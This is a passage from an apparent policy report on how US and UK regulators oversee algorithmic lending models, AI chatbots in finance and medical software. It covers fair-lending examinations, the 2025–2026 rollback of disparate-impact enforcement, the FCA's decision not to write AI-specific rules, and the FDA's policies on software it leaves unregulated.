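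Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the duty applies to complex models, and they face much less pressure to comply with it. The CFPB told its staff not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents while it reviewed them, though it added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Its later statements also suggest less pressure on lenders. According to Orrick's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*, the CFPB's December 2025 report on its 2024 fair-lending work, which had included automated systems for issuing credit cards, described a significant change of policy since then.

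States can enforce the same duty, so a lender that reads the withdrawal as permission to ignore it takes a risk. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest, partly over inaccurate refusal notices, two months after the CFPB withdrew the circulars.

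## Bank examinations: fair lending and model risk

The CFPB issued and withdrew its circulars on credit denials publicly, but much of the federal pressure on lenders that use algorithms was private. Examiners from the CFPB and the bank regulators visited lenders, asked how they tested their models for discrimination, and told them what to fix. This gave lenders a reason to look for bias, one that companies in most other industries lacked. The pressure depended on what officials told examiners to look for, and the CFPB changed its instructions in a three-page memo in April 2025.

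### Inside lenders' fair-lending teams

Outsiders see almost nothing of an examination, so for *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had worked on either side of one. The researchers approached more than 100 people through professional contacts and referrals, and 35 agreed to interviews of up to an hour. They included engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organizations. One researcher interpreted each transcript and a colleague checked the interpretation.

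Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination. The procedures were broadly similar. The lender rates each model by risk, which depends largely on how directly the model affects customers. Staff then check the model's inputs for variables that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Some lenders keep a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of variables that need more analysis and a green list of variables with a clear link to repaying a loan. The riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, are also tested for disparate impact.

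One common test is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the approval rate for a protected group by the rate for a comparison group. If a new model approves 30% more applicants in both groups, the ratio stays the same even though the gap between the two rates widens. Lenders chose different measures and thresholds for concern. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the disparity worse.

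These tests require data on race, which lenders generally have only for mortgages. In 2014 the CFPB published a white paper on a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and neighborhood. The paper was not binding, but lenders could expect examiners to accept the method, and many adopted it.

### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

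Borrowers can sue over credit discrimination, but the people Black and colleagues interviewed worried much more about examiners. A lawyer at one lender said the search for fairer models was "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than to avoid litigation. A vendor said that nobody did this work out of kindness: "They do it because they're afraid of regulation."

A rejected applicant can't see the model or how it treated anyone else, but an examiner can ask for its documentation and return to check that the lender has fixed any problems. If the lender hasn't, the regulator can open a formal case. Employment law has no equivalent to these examinations. The federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has wronged them.

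Public cases still helped one lawyer's fair-lending team, which used each new settlement to argue inside the company for higher standards. Companies tended not to do this work where regulators did not press for it. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular bias testing there. Another said that testing without a legal mandate could add legal risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against the company.

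Fair-lending staff owe their jobs to regulation, so they may overstate its importance. But lenders gain little by admitting that they would skip fair-lending work without regulation, and the comparison with insurance also suggests that regulation matters.

Examiners' habits also limit fair lending testing. The law protects age, religion, national origin and other characteristics, but one engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex and saw no need to develop tests for the others while regulators were satisfied.

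### The search for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a disparity is supposed to look for another model that meets its business need with a smaller disparity. Most interviewees described a method called drop-one analysis, in which staff remove one variable, retrain the model, check whether the disparity shrinks, and repeat with the next variable. This suits a short scorecard, but a machine-learning model with hundreds of related variables can often recover the missing information from the others. One interviewee called the method "old school" and said it no longer worked. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

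The result depends heavily on how much accuracy the lender will give up. One measure of accuracy is the KS statistic, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. An interviewee described modelers who had a model scoring 0.50 and rejected alternatives scoring 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. The approval figures below are invented to show what could be at stake.

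| Model | KS | White applicants approved, per 100 | Black applicants approved, per 100 | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.50 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Alternative A | 0.49 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Alternative B | 0.48 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 |
| Alternative C | 0.40 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy keeps the current model, one that accepts a 2% loss can switch to alternative A, and one that accepts 5% can switch to B and approve nine more of every 100 Black applicants. The same interviewee said that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Upstart and its monitor also disagreed about whether a lender should accept such a loss.

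The fair-lending team usually only advises. An executive may reject the fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. One interviewee called the argument over acceptable losses "the source of half of my misery in life."

Many lenders also kept data on race away from the people who built the models, because they feared that using it, even to reduce a disparity, could count as intentional discrimination. At one firm, modelers whose model failed the test had to change it without seeing the analysis. Another firm gave its modelers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, to keep them from working out the underlying data by trial and error.

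### What vague expectations allowed

Regulators expected lenders to test and search, but never specified a method, a threshold or an acceptable loss of accuracy. An interviewee who had been both an engineer and a regulator doubted they had seen any two institutions do it exactly the same way.

Some lenders used this freedom to experiment. One engineer's firm searched widely across possible model designs and used demographic data only to compare the finished models, which satisfied its lawyers. Another engineer's firm trained two neural networks against each other to reduce bias, which the engineer found far more effective than drop-one analysis.

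Other lenders did the minimum. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change. Some firms accepted no loss of performance, which made it very hard for any alternative model to qualify. The work was then mostly writing a memo for examiners that described the model, its disparities and the business reasons for keeping it. One interviewee said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search for alternatives.

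Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to publish a number. Black and colleagues warn that a prescribed list of methods might have shut out better ones. But a regulator could have specified how much accuracy a lender should be willing to give up and left the choice of method open. That would have made token searches harder without stopping lenders from experimenting.

The secrecy of examinations may have encouraged lenders to speak frankly to examiners, but it kept outsiders from finding out which methods worked and could entrench weak methods that the industry preferred.

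The interviews can't show how common each practice was. Black and colleagues did not talk to smaller lenders or state regulators, and they recruited interviewees largely through their own networks. The interviewees also had reasons to make their employers look good. The study did not measure whether this testing got more people approved for loans.

### How the 2011 guidance on models gained force

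Examiners also check whether a bank's models are accurate. For 15 years they worked from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), published by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

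The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. This covered both traditional credit scorecards and machine-learning systems. "Model risk" meant the harm from acting on a model that is wrong, or from using a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model trained on middle-aged homeowners to students.

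The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter, summarizes what a bank should do:

- Keep an inventory of its models, including those in development or recently retired.
- Document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works.
- Have people validate it who did not build it and have no stake in the result, even if the bank bought it from a vendor.
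- Compare its predictions with what happened, and review it at least once a year.
- Make sure critics have the incentive, competence and influence to get a bad model changed, which the guidance called "effective challenge".

If a model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank would normally have to adjust or rebuild it.

The guidance was not binding, but the agencies wrote it for examiners to use in assessing banks. A federal statute forbids "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, and an examiner could criticize a bank on that ground after finding that nobody had independently checked its main credit model. Since 2021 the agencies' regulations have barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners can still criticize the practice itself, and a bank that will face the same examiners next year has little reason to dispute whether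 a criticism rests on the practice or on the guidance.

Small banks seem to have treated the guidance as requirements. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 bulletin in which the agency had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. This fits Parrillo's finding that firms with regular examiners tend to follow nonbinding guidance.

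### The 2026 revision leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and validation, but relaxes much of the detail.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
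| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Simple spreadsheets | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Status | Banks "should ensure" their policies are consistent with it | No criticism for departing from it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies left out generative AI and "agentic" AI, which takes actions by itself, because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models are still covered, including those that score loan applicants. A bank that uses a language model to summarize loan files has only its own controls and the general ban on unsafe practices to rely on. The old definition of a model would have fit such a tool poorly because it required a quantitative output.

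The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI before going further, which is a reasonable way to avoid locking in a standard too early. But until the agencies write one, each bank has to learn from its own examiners what they consider safe, and other banks and the public can't see the answers.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. Many will probably keep the procedures they have already paid for, at least for a while. The change matters most for smaller banks that buy credit models from vendors, since the new guidance generally excludes them unless their models are numerous or complex enough to pose a significant risk.

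### A memo ends the statistical reviews

The agencies at least published and explained the new guidance on models, whereas the CFPB changed its fair-lending examinations through an internal instruction. On April 16, 2025, Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, told staff in *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities* (Paoletta, 2025) that they would no longer review lenders for bias "based solely on statistical evidence". He limited the agency to cases with proof of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims.

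That rules out almost all evidence of discrimination by an algorithm. A model trained on past loans has no motive to uncover, and the people it discriminates against rarely know that it did. The main evidence is a statistical comparison of how the model treats different groups.

The memo also cut the number of examinations and similar reviews by half and made student loans, peer-to-peer lending and consumer data low priorities. It shifted attention back to the largest banks from nonbank lenders, which had accounted for more than 60% of the agency's supervision. Nonbank online lenders therefore had less reason to expect an examination.

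The new policy required no public comment, published reasons or waiting period. American Banker's *CFPB shifts enforcement to states, stops nonbank oversight* reports that the memo appeared on X. Price would probably call the policy a license, but under *Heckler* critics had little chance of challenging it in court.

A week later, President Trump issued an executive order giving disparate-impact claims low priority, and the bank regulators made changes just as easily. In August 2025 the FDIC deleted every reference to disparate impact from its examination manual, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The OCC also removed the references from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

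### The rule on Regulation B

The CFPB then changed the regulation itself. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognized disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as the "effects test". On November 13, 2025, the agency proposed removing the test, according to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, largely as proposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21.

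Under the new text, a neutral practice cannot violate the act through its effects alone. A lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race to intentionally favor or disadvantage people. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programs.

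The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB decided that the best reading of those words covers only intentional discrimination. Its opponents respond that the Supreme Court allowed claims based on effects, known as disparate impact, under similar wording in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and that Congress had that case in mind when it expanded the act in 1976. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. Black and colleagues report that courts have consistently read the act to cover disparate impact. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge will decide the question without deferring to the CFPB.

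### Two lawsuits

On May 27, 2026, two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in federal court in Washington along with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lending models. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges both the rule's procedure and its reading of the statute. The CFPB allowed 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving, and did not convene the panel of small businesses that the plaintiffs say the law required. The plaintiffs also argue that Russell Vought, the acting director, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

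BLDS and SolasAI say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on testing. They have an interest in saying so, and a complaint is only an allegation. But the interviewees had predicted that lenders would cut back once regulators stopped asking about testing.

The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule for written arguments that runs until January 12, 2027, so lenders will have worked under the new rule for almost six months before the court has them all.

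On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit challenges the same three parts of the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs in these suits risk a ruling that would prevent a later CFPB from restoring the effects test. Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well hold that the act never covered disparate impact. Only Congress could then restore the test.

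### The FTC follows

The FTC enforces the same act against many lenders that are not banks, such as car dealers that arrange loans. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also ended attempts to treat discrimination as an unfair practice under Section 5, a theory that a majority of commissioners first adopted in 2022. EPIC had made a similar argument when it told the agency that biased AI systems were probably unfair.

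The FTC mainly argues that fear of liability forces companies to take account of race. It says almost any policy affects some groups more than others, so companies can reliably protect themselves from liability only by balancing outcomes by race. It also criticizes estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, which can be badly wrong for individuals.

The criticism of these estimates has some merit, but the claim about racial balancing doesn't match what lenders described to Black and colleagues. If anything, lenders found it too easy to defend disparities. Many kept data on race away from their modelers, justified disparities on business grounds and turned down fairer models over tiny losses of accuracy.

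The FTC will still bring cases over intentional discrimination. It also reviewed its past settlements and changed the compliance duties in three Biden-era ones, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. A later commission could abandon the policy against disparate impact claims as easily as this one adopted it.

### Undoing a memo and undoing a rule

| | CFPB memo | Regulation B rule |
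|---|---|---|
| Time from first step to effect | None | 250 days |
| Public comment | None | 32 days |
| Lawsuits over disparate impact | None likely to succeed | Two by the end of October 2026 |
| What it changed | What examiners look for | What the regulation forbids |
| Protection for lenders | None | Good-faith defense |
| How a later CFPB could reverse it | Another memo | Another rulemaking |

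The memo stopped the statistical reviews 15 months before the rule took effect. An agency that only wanted to end examinations for disparate impact would not have needed the rule, which gave opponents something to sue over.

But the rule does more for lenders than the memo did. Under the memo alone, a lender whose model had an unjustified disparate impact could still be sued for violating Regulation B. The rule gives lenders the act's good-faith defense, which Upstart's first letter did not. Lenders that stop testing now can therefore claim protection for what they did while the rule was in force, even if courts later invalidate it.

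A later director could withdraw the memo in a day, but restoring the examinations would take longer. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), an advocacy group, says the CFPB has moved to fire more than half of the staff who led its fair-lending work. Lenders that have disbanded their testing teams would also need time to rebuild them.

Restoring the effects test would take another rulemaking. The CFPB went from proposal to final rule in about five months, which is fast for a contested rule, and opponents now cite that haste as a ground for vacating it. A new rulemaking that moved as quickly would run the same risk.

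A court-approved settlement is harder for the government to undo than an agency's own order. The Justice Department had settled with Lakeland Bank over redlining, the practice of avoiding certain neighborhoods because of the race of the people who live there. In August 2026 the government lost a bid to end the settlement early (Martinez, 2026, *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's redlining deal*). Opponents had argued that the bank's new owner still had to pay out millions of dollars in mortgage subsidies. Because a court had approved the settlement, the government couldn't cancel it on its own, the way the FTC canceled its order against Rytr.

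The Fair Housing Act still protects mortgage borrowers from disparate impact, and some state laws cover other loans. Massachusetts settled with Earnest under state law three months after the memo. Paoletta had justified the cuts partly by saying states could do some of the work. States can examine many of the lenders they license, but federal law generally bars them from examining national banks, so a state that suspects a problem with a national bank's credit model usually has to sue. Lenders told Black and colleagues they worried much less about lawsuits than about examinations.

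## The UK Financial Conduct Authority's decision not to write AI rules

US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of about 50,000 financial firms, believes its existing rules cover AI. It says on its website that it does not plan "to introduce extra regulations for AI".

The FCA first committed not to write AI rules in a January 2025 letter to the prime minister about economic growth. Its main argument is that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, gave the example of credit decisions. She said other jurisdictions had treated these as high-risk and a regulator might have kept AI out of them altogether, but the FCA had since seen many cases in which borrowers did better when AI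 was used. The FCA also has a secondary duty to support growth and competitiveness. Its officials told the committee that this did not push them towards a light touch, though the letter's focus on growth suggests it may have had some influence.

### What the existing duties require of a chatbot

The FCA can do without AI rules partly because it already has a very broad rule. The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA adopted it after two public consultations and published the final text four months before ChatGPT appeared. The Duty binds firms like any other FCA rule, so the FCA's flexible approach to AI depends on formal rulemaking.

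The FCA also relies on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. Each executive must take reasonable steps to keep their part under effective control and compliant with the rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

Suppose a bank launches a chatbot that talks to customers about savings, pensions and debt.

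| Duty | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Products meet the needs of their target customers | Decide whom the chatbot is for, and check that it works for them |
| Products offer fair value | Make sure it does not steer people towards poor-value accounts |
| Communications meet customers' information needs | Test whether customers understand its answers, including those about charges |
| Support meets customers' needs | Let customers reach a person when the chatbot cannot help |
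| A senior manager is accountable | Name the executive responsible, who must be able to show reasonable steps |

The chatbot also has to stay within the bank's permissions. Recommending a particular investment to a particular customer is regulated advice, which a firm needs authorization to give. Rusu described a firm that was building a similar product and would have to program it to decline questions about a customer's personal situation. This protects people from bad advice but leaves many without any advice, since only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice.

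The bank must also monitor results. If the chatbot wrongly told one customer in 100 that a fixed-rate account has no early withdrawal charge, it would mislead 1,000 people in a month with 100,000 conversations. Staff who read 50 random conversations each month would miss the error about 60% of the time. If they read 500, they would miss it less than 1% of the time. The Consumer Duty requires the bank to look for such problems, but it does not specify how many conversations to read.

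David Geale, who runs the FCA's work on payments and digital finance, told the MPs that supervisors look at what a product was designed to do, what customers got and what controls the firm had. Supervisors also watch complaints, but they would not inspect the model. Geale conceded that they probably could not spot a bad piece of data themselves.

On personal accountability, Geale said that "I did not understand it" is not a defense. Yet in a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the models their firms used. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave the MPs a more workable standard, in which the understanding a firm needs grows with the risk. A firm would need to understand a trading agent better than a research assistant, for example. But an executive in charge of a chatbot would still have to guess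 how much understanding is enough. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), some firms said that uncertainty over "reasonable steps" slows them down because managers fear personal consequences.

### How outcome duties soften

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a duty to deliver good outcomes is much weaker in practice than it sounds. Taken literally, the duty would make a firm responsible whenever its chatbot misled customers, whether a person or a model made the mistake. But once a regulator publishes guidance, its enforcement policy often states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance need only fix the problem for the future. Regulators mostly ask for good governance, which can reduce risk but not remove it, so heavy penalties for an isolated failure are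 hard to justify. The resulting standard is something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, softened the duties further by telling a banking conference that the agency would not "come after you every time something goes wrong", according to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025). BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA would step in over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". A bank could expect to be left alone if it caught the chatbot's error within weeks and repaid its customers, but not if it ignored complaints for a year.

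Rathi's promise is a policy statement made in a speech. It does not define "egregious", and the next chief executive could drop it without notice. But it is easier to defend than the FTC's promise on age checks, because it does not exempt a whole category of violations from enforcement in advance.

Making leniency depend on dealing with failures may also improve firms' incentives. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can use against a firm, which gives firms a reason not to look. But a firm has to find its failures before it can deal with them. This works only if the FCA treats poor monitoring as a serious failure in itself. Otherwise, a bank that rereads 50 conversations may face less risk of enforcement than one that rereads 500.

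### Widespread AI and no known AI cases

AI is now common in British finance. In a survey published in November 2024, 75% of 118 firms used it and another 10% planned to within three years. In June 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) put adoption at more than 80%, citing other studies.

Enforcement has not grown with it. In October 2025 an MP asked whether the FCA had ever intervened because a firm was not managing its AI properly. Geale knew of no such case. The closest example was an older case in which the agency took enforcement action in the high-cost, short-term loan market because a firm did not adequately understand its algorithm and customers got poor results. As of early December 2026, the FCA appears to have brought no public case over AI since the MP's question.

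The lack of cases has several possible explanations. There may be little harm to find, since about 70% of the uses in the survey were low-impact, such as identity checks, and FCA officials describe firms as cautious. The agency may also be missing harm, since supervisors who rely on complaints will not hear from customers who never realize that a chatbot misled them. Or it may be finding problems and settling them privately, though Geale's answer makes that less likely for the period before October 2025. Detection may improve, since the agency is trialing AI to review complaints, case files and reports of suspicious activity, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

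### Testing AI with the regulator

The FCA has put more visible effort into helping firms test AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives computing power, software from the chipmaker Nvidia and artificial datasets to firms with early ideas. AI Live Testing is for firms with a finished product they are ready to try on real customers.

Under the FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), a firm must show that it has already tested its system and has a plan to monitor it. It then works with FCA staff for about six months and shares its data and test results. Purely internal uses, such as human resources, may not qualify. The agency wanted to learn how to judge whether a model is robust enough, how much bias a firm should remove, and what to do about a useful model that nobody can explain.

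More than 50 firms had applied to the program by October 2025. The FCA named seven in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and brought in Advai, a British company that tests AI systems. A second group was due to start in April 2026. The agency planned for five to ten firms in each group, so the program can help it learn about AI but is too small to supervise AI across 50,000 firms.

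The FCA offers participants "regulatory comfort" but no general exemption from enforcement. This comfort may include individual guidance, or a waiver or modification of a rule. Under its handbook, the FCA treats a firm that follows its written individual guidance as having complied with the relevant rule, though this does not affect customers' rights. A waiver goes further and changes the rule itself for that firm. It therefore gives stronger protection than the CFPB's no-action letters to Upstart, which left the underlying law in place. By law the FCA can grant a waiver only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the agency's objectives.

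A few firms asked for a safe harbor, under which participants who disclosed failures would be treated leniently, and some wanted the testing kept separate from ordinary supervision. Their worry is understandable, because a firm that shares its test results gives evidence to the agency that can punish it.

Bobby Dean, an MP on the Treasury Committee, raised the concern that firms feel safer entering the market after a period in a sandbox, so limiting places could hold back those left out. Rusu replied that the FCA accepts about 30% of applicants and publishes the results. The FCA also promised an evaluation report on AI Live Testing. Published results let other firms learn from the tests but do not give them a waiver.

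### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In a January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinizes financial policy, accused the FCA and the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee wanted stress tests for market shocks that AI might cause. It also asked the FCA for guidance, by the end of 2026, on what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand those firms' AI systems.

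The committee's stronger point was that firms did not know what the existing duties required. It could make this point without showing that the FCA lacked the power to act. The FCA's own consultation supports the point, since many of the 67 respondents to the testing proposal asked for clearer expectations. However, only 15 respondents were regulated firms, and consultants and companies that sell AI governance have an interest in more guidance.

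The Treasury Committee can only make recommendations. In April 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*). The FCA cited its testing schemes and a 2024 publication on how its rules apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). The Treasury said it expected to decide during 2026 which technology suppliers to designate as "critical third parties", which would let financial regulators impose duties on them directly.

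### The Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked one of its own executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded in July that the regulatory framework "remains sound". No firm asked to change the accountability of senior managers, but respondents wanted clarity about how the current regime applies. Mills was not an outsider, since he had helped to build the Consumer Duty, and firms seldom ask for stricter rules. But the Treasury Committee had also called for clarity.

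Mills was less comfortable about accountability as AI gains autonomy. The review describes five roles a human might have as that happens: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An employee who approves each payment can answer for it, but one who only observes thousands of automatic payments may be unable to explain any of them. Reed and colleagues quote the review's warning that AI systems might make decisions for which the regulator can hold no one responsible. They add that the FCA had seemed unlikely to accept a system's autonomy as an excuse, but that Mills left the question to later reform.

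Mills also found that the FCA cannot keep supervising only one firm at a time. Suppose ten banks build chatbots on the same language model, and an update makes all ten slightly worse at explaining debt. Each bank might see a few more complaints and think little of it. Only someone looking across all ten would notice the cause. One of the review's seven recommendations is that the FCA use AI to look for such patterns.

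The largest gap concerns companies the FCA does not regulate. In a survey of more than 5,000 consumers for the review, about 26% trusted general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realized that they would have no formal route to compensation. A customer misled by a bank's chatbot can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay, but someone misled by a general chatbot usually doesn't have that option. Mills recommended adapting the boundary of regulation, which is mostly up to the government and Parliament.

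The FCA followed in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision and testing. It warned firms about relying too heavily on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). In November the agency launched a collection of real examples of AI adoption. It also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, though expectations carry much less weight with companies that need no FCA license.

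The FCA published its guidance in October, within the committee's deadline. It did much of what its critics had asked, but it rejected their description of it and still wrote no AI rule. This kind of guidance has the drawback that Reed and colleagues describe, because a bank that copied every good example could argue that it had done enough even if its chatbot misled people.

### Fewer lawsuits and one conduct regulator

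American agencies often avoid rules because companies sue to overturn them. The FCA faces less of this risk. British firms can ask a court to review its rules, but they seldom do, and they must normally apply within three months. In a 2011 case, the British Bankers' Association challenged the FCA's predecessor over compensation for mis-sold insurance. The banks argued that they could not owe compensation under broad principles if they had followed the specific rules. The High Court disagreed, which helps explain why a British regulator can rely on general duties with some confidence.

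The FCA's reluctance to write AI rules probably reflects its stated concern about speed. The Consumer Duty took 26 months from first proposal to taking effect. Rathi says the frontier of AI moves every three to six months, so it would move at least four times before a rule made at that pace took effect. This is a good argument against rules about particular techniques, but a poor one against a rule on how firms monitor customer outcomes or keep records, since the Consumer Duty predates ChatGPT and still applies to chatbots.

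Britain also has a single conduct regulator for lenders, brokers, insurers and advisers, work that the United States divides among the SEC, the CFPB, the FTC and the states. A British bank therefore gets one interpretation of its duties to customers, although other bodies oversee data protection and the bank's financial soundness. The drawback is that no British body has quite the role Massachusetts played when it pursued Earnest after the CFPB had pulled back. Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Consumer Duty. They can go to the ombudsman, who need not wait for the FCA to act, but only if they discover that something went wrong.

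## The FDA: medical software left alone and a rule struck down

Britain's FCA can rely on its general duties to govern AI because those duties already bind every firm it regulates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has almost the opposite problem, because Congress defined a medical device so broadly that the agency has to keep announcing which devices it will not regulate.

A medical device is, roughly, any product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so both a phone app and an MRI scanner can qualify. Makers of riskier devices need the FDA's permission before they sell them, and most makers must at least register. The FDA has had public policies of leniency towards some software since 2013, and towards tests that laboratories design for their own use since the 1990s.

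### The software the FDA ignores

The FDA keeps a public list of software that it will not regulate because the risk is low, though the software may meet the definition of a device. The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* describes two main groups. The first helps patients manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment. An example is an app that warns people with asthma about bad air nearby. The second automates simple tasks for health workers. Makers of either kind do not have to register or apply for review.

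This promise protects a company more than the FTC's promise on age checks does, because states and private parties generally cannot sue to enforce federal device law, though an injured patient can still sue under state law. The FDA can change the promise quickly. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorized device. Six months later the agency relaxed its policy on wellness products that measure things like blood pressure, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports.

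A company decides for itself whether the FDA's enforcement discretion covers its software. The National Institutes of Health explainer *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) advises innovators to document how they reached that conclusion in case a regulator asks. Because makers of such software don't register, the FDA has no complete record of the products it is leaving alone.

In December 2016 Congress wrote part of this leniency into law. The 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software, including some electronic patient records and tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle, from the definition of a device. The FDA can't revoke these exemptions by changing its policy. It can bring a product back under regulation only by finding, after notice and comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

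### Four tests for software that advises doctors

The hardest of the five categories is clinical decision support, software that helps a doctor or nurse choose a diagnosis or treatment. It escapes regulation only if it passes four tests, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as lab results, a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
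- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

In 2022 the FDA read these tests strictly. It had earlier drafted a policy of leniency for low-risk software that failed them, based on an international scheme for ranking risk. Cooley's *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) explains that the agency stopped using that scheme as the basis for its policy. The FDA also decided that software offering a single answer instead of a list of options failed the third test, partly because people defer too readily to a machine's single answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health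 committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute.

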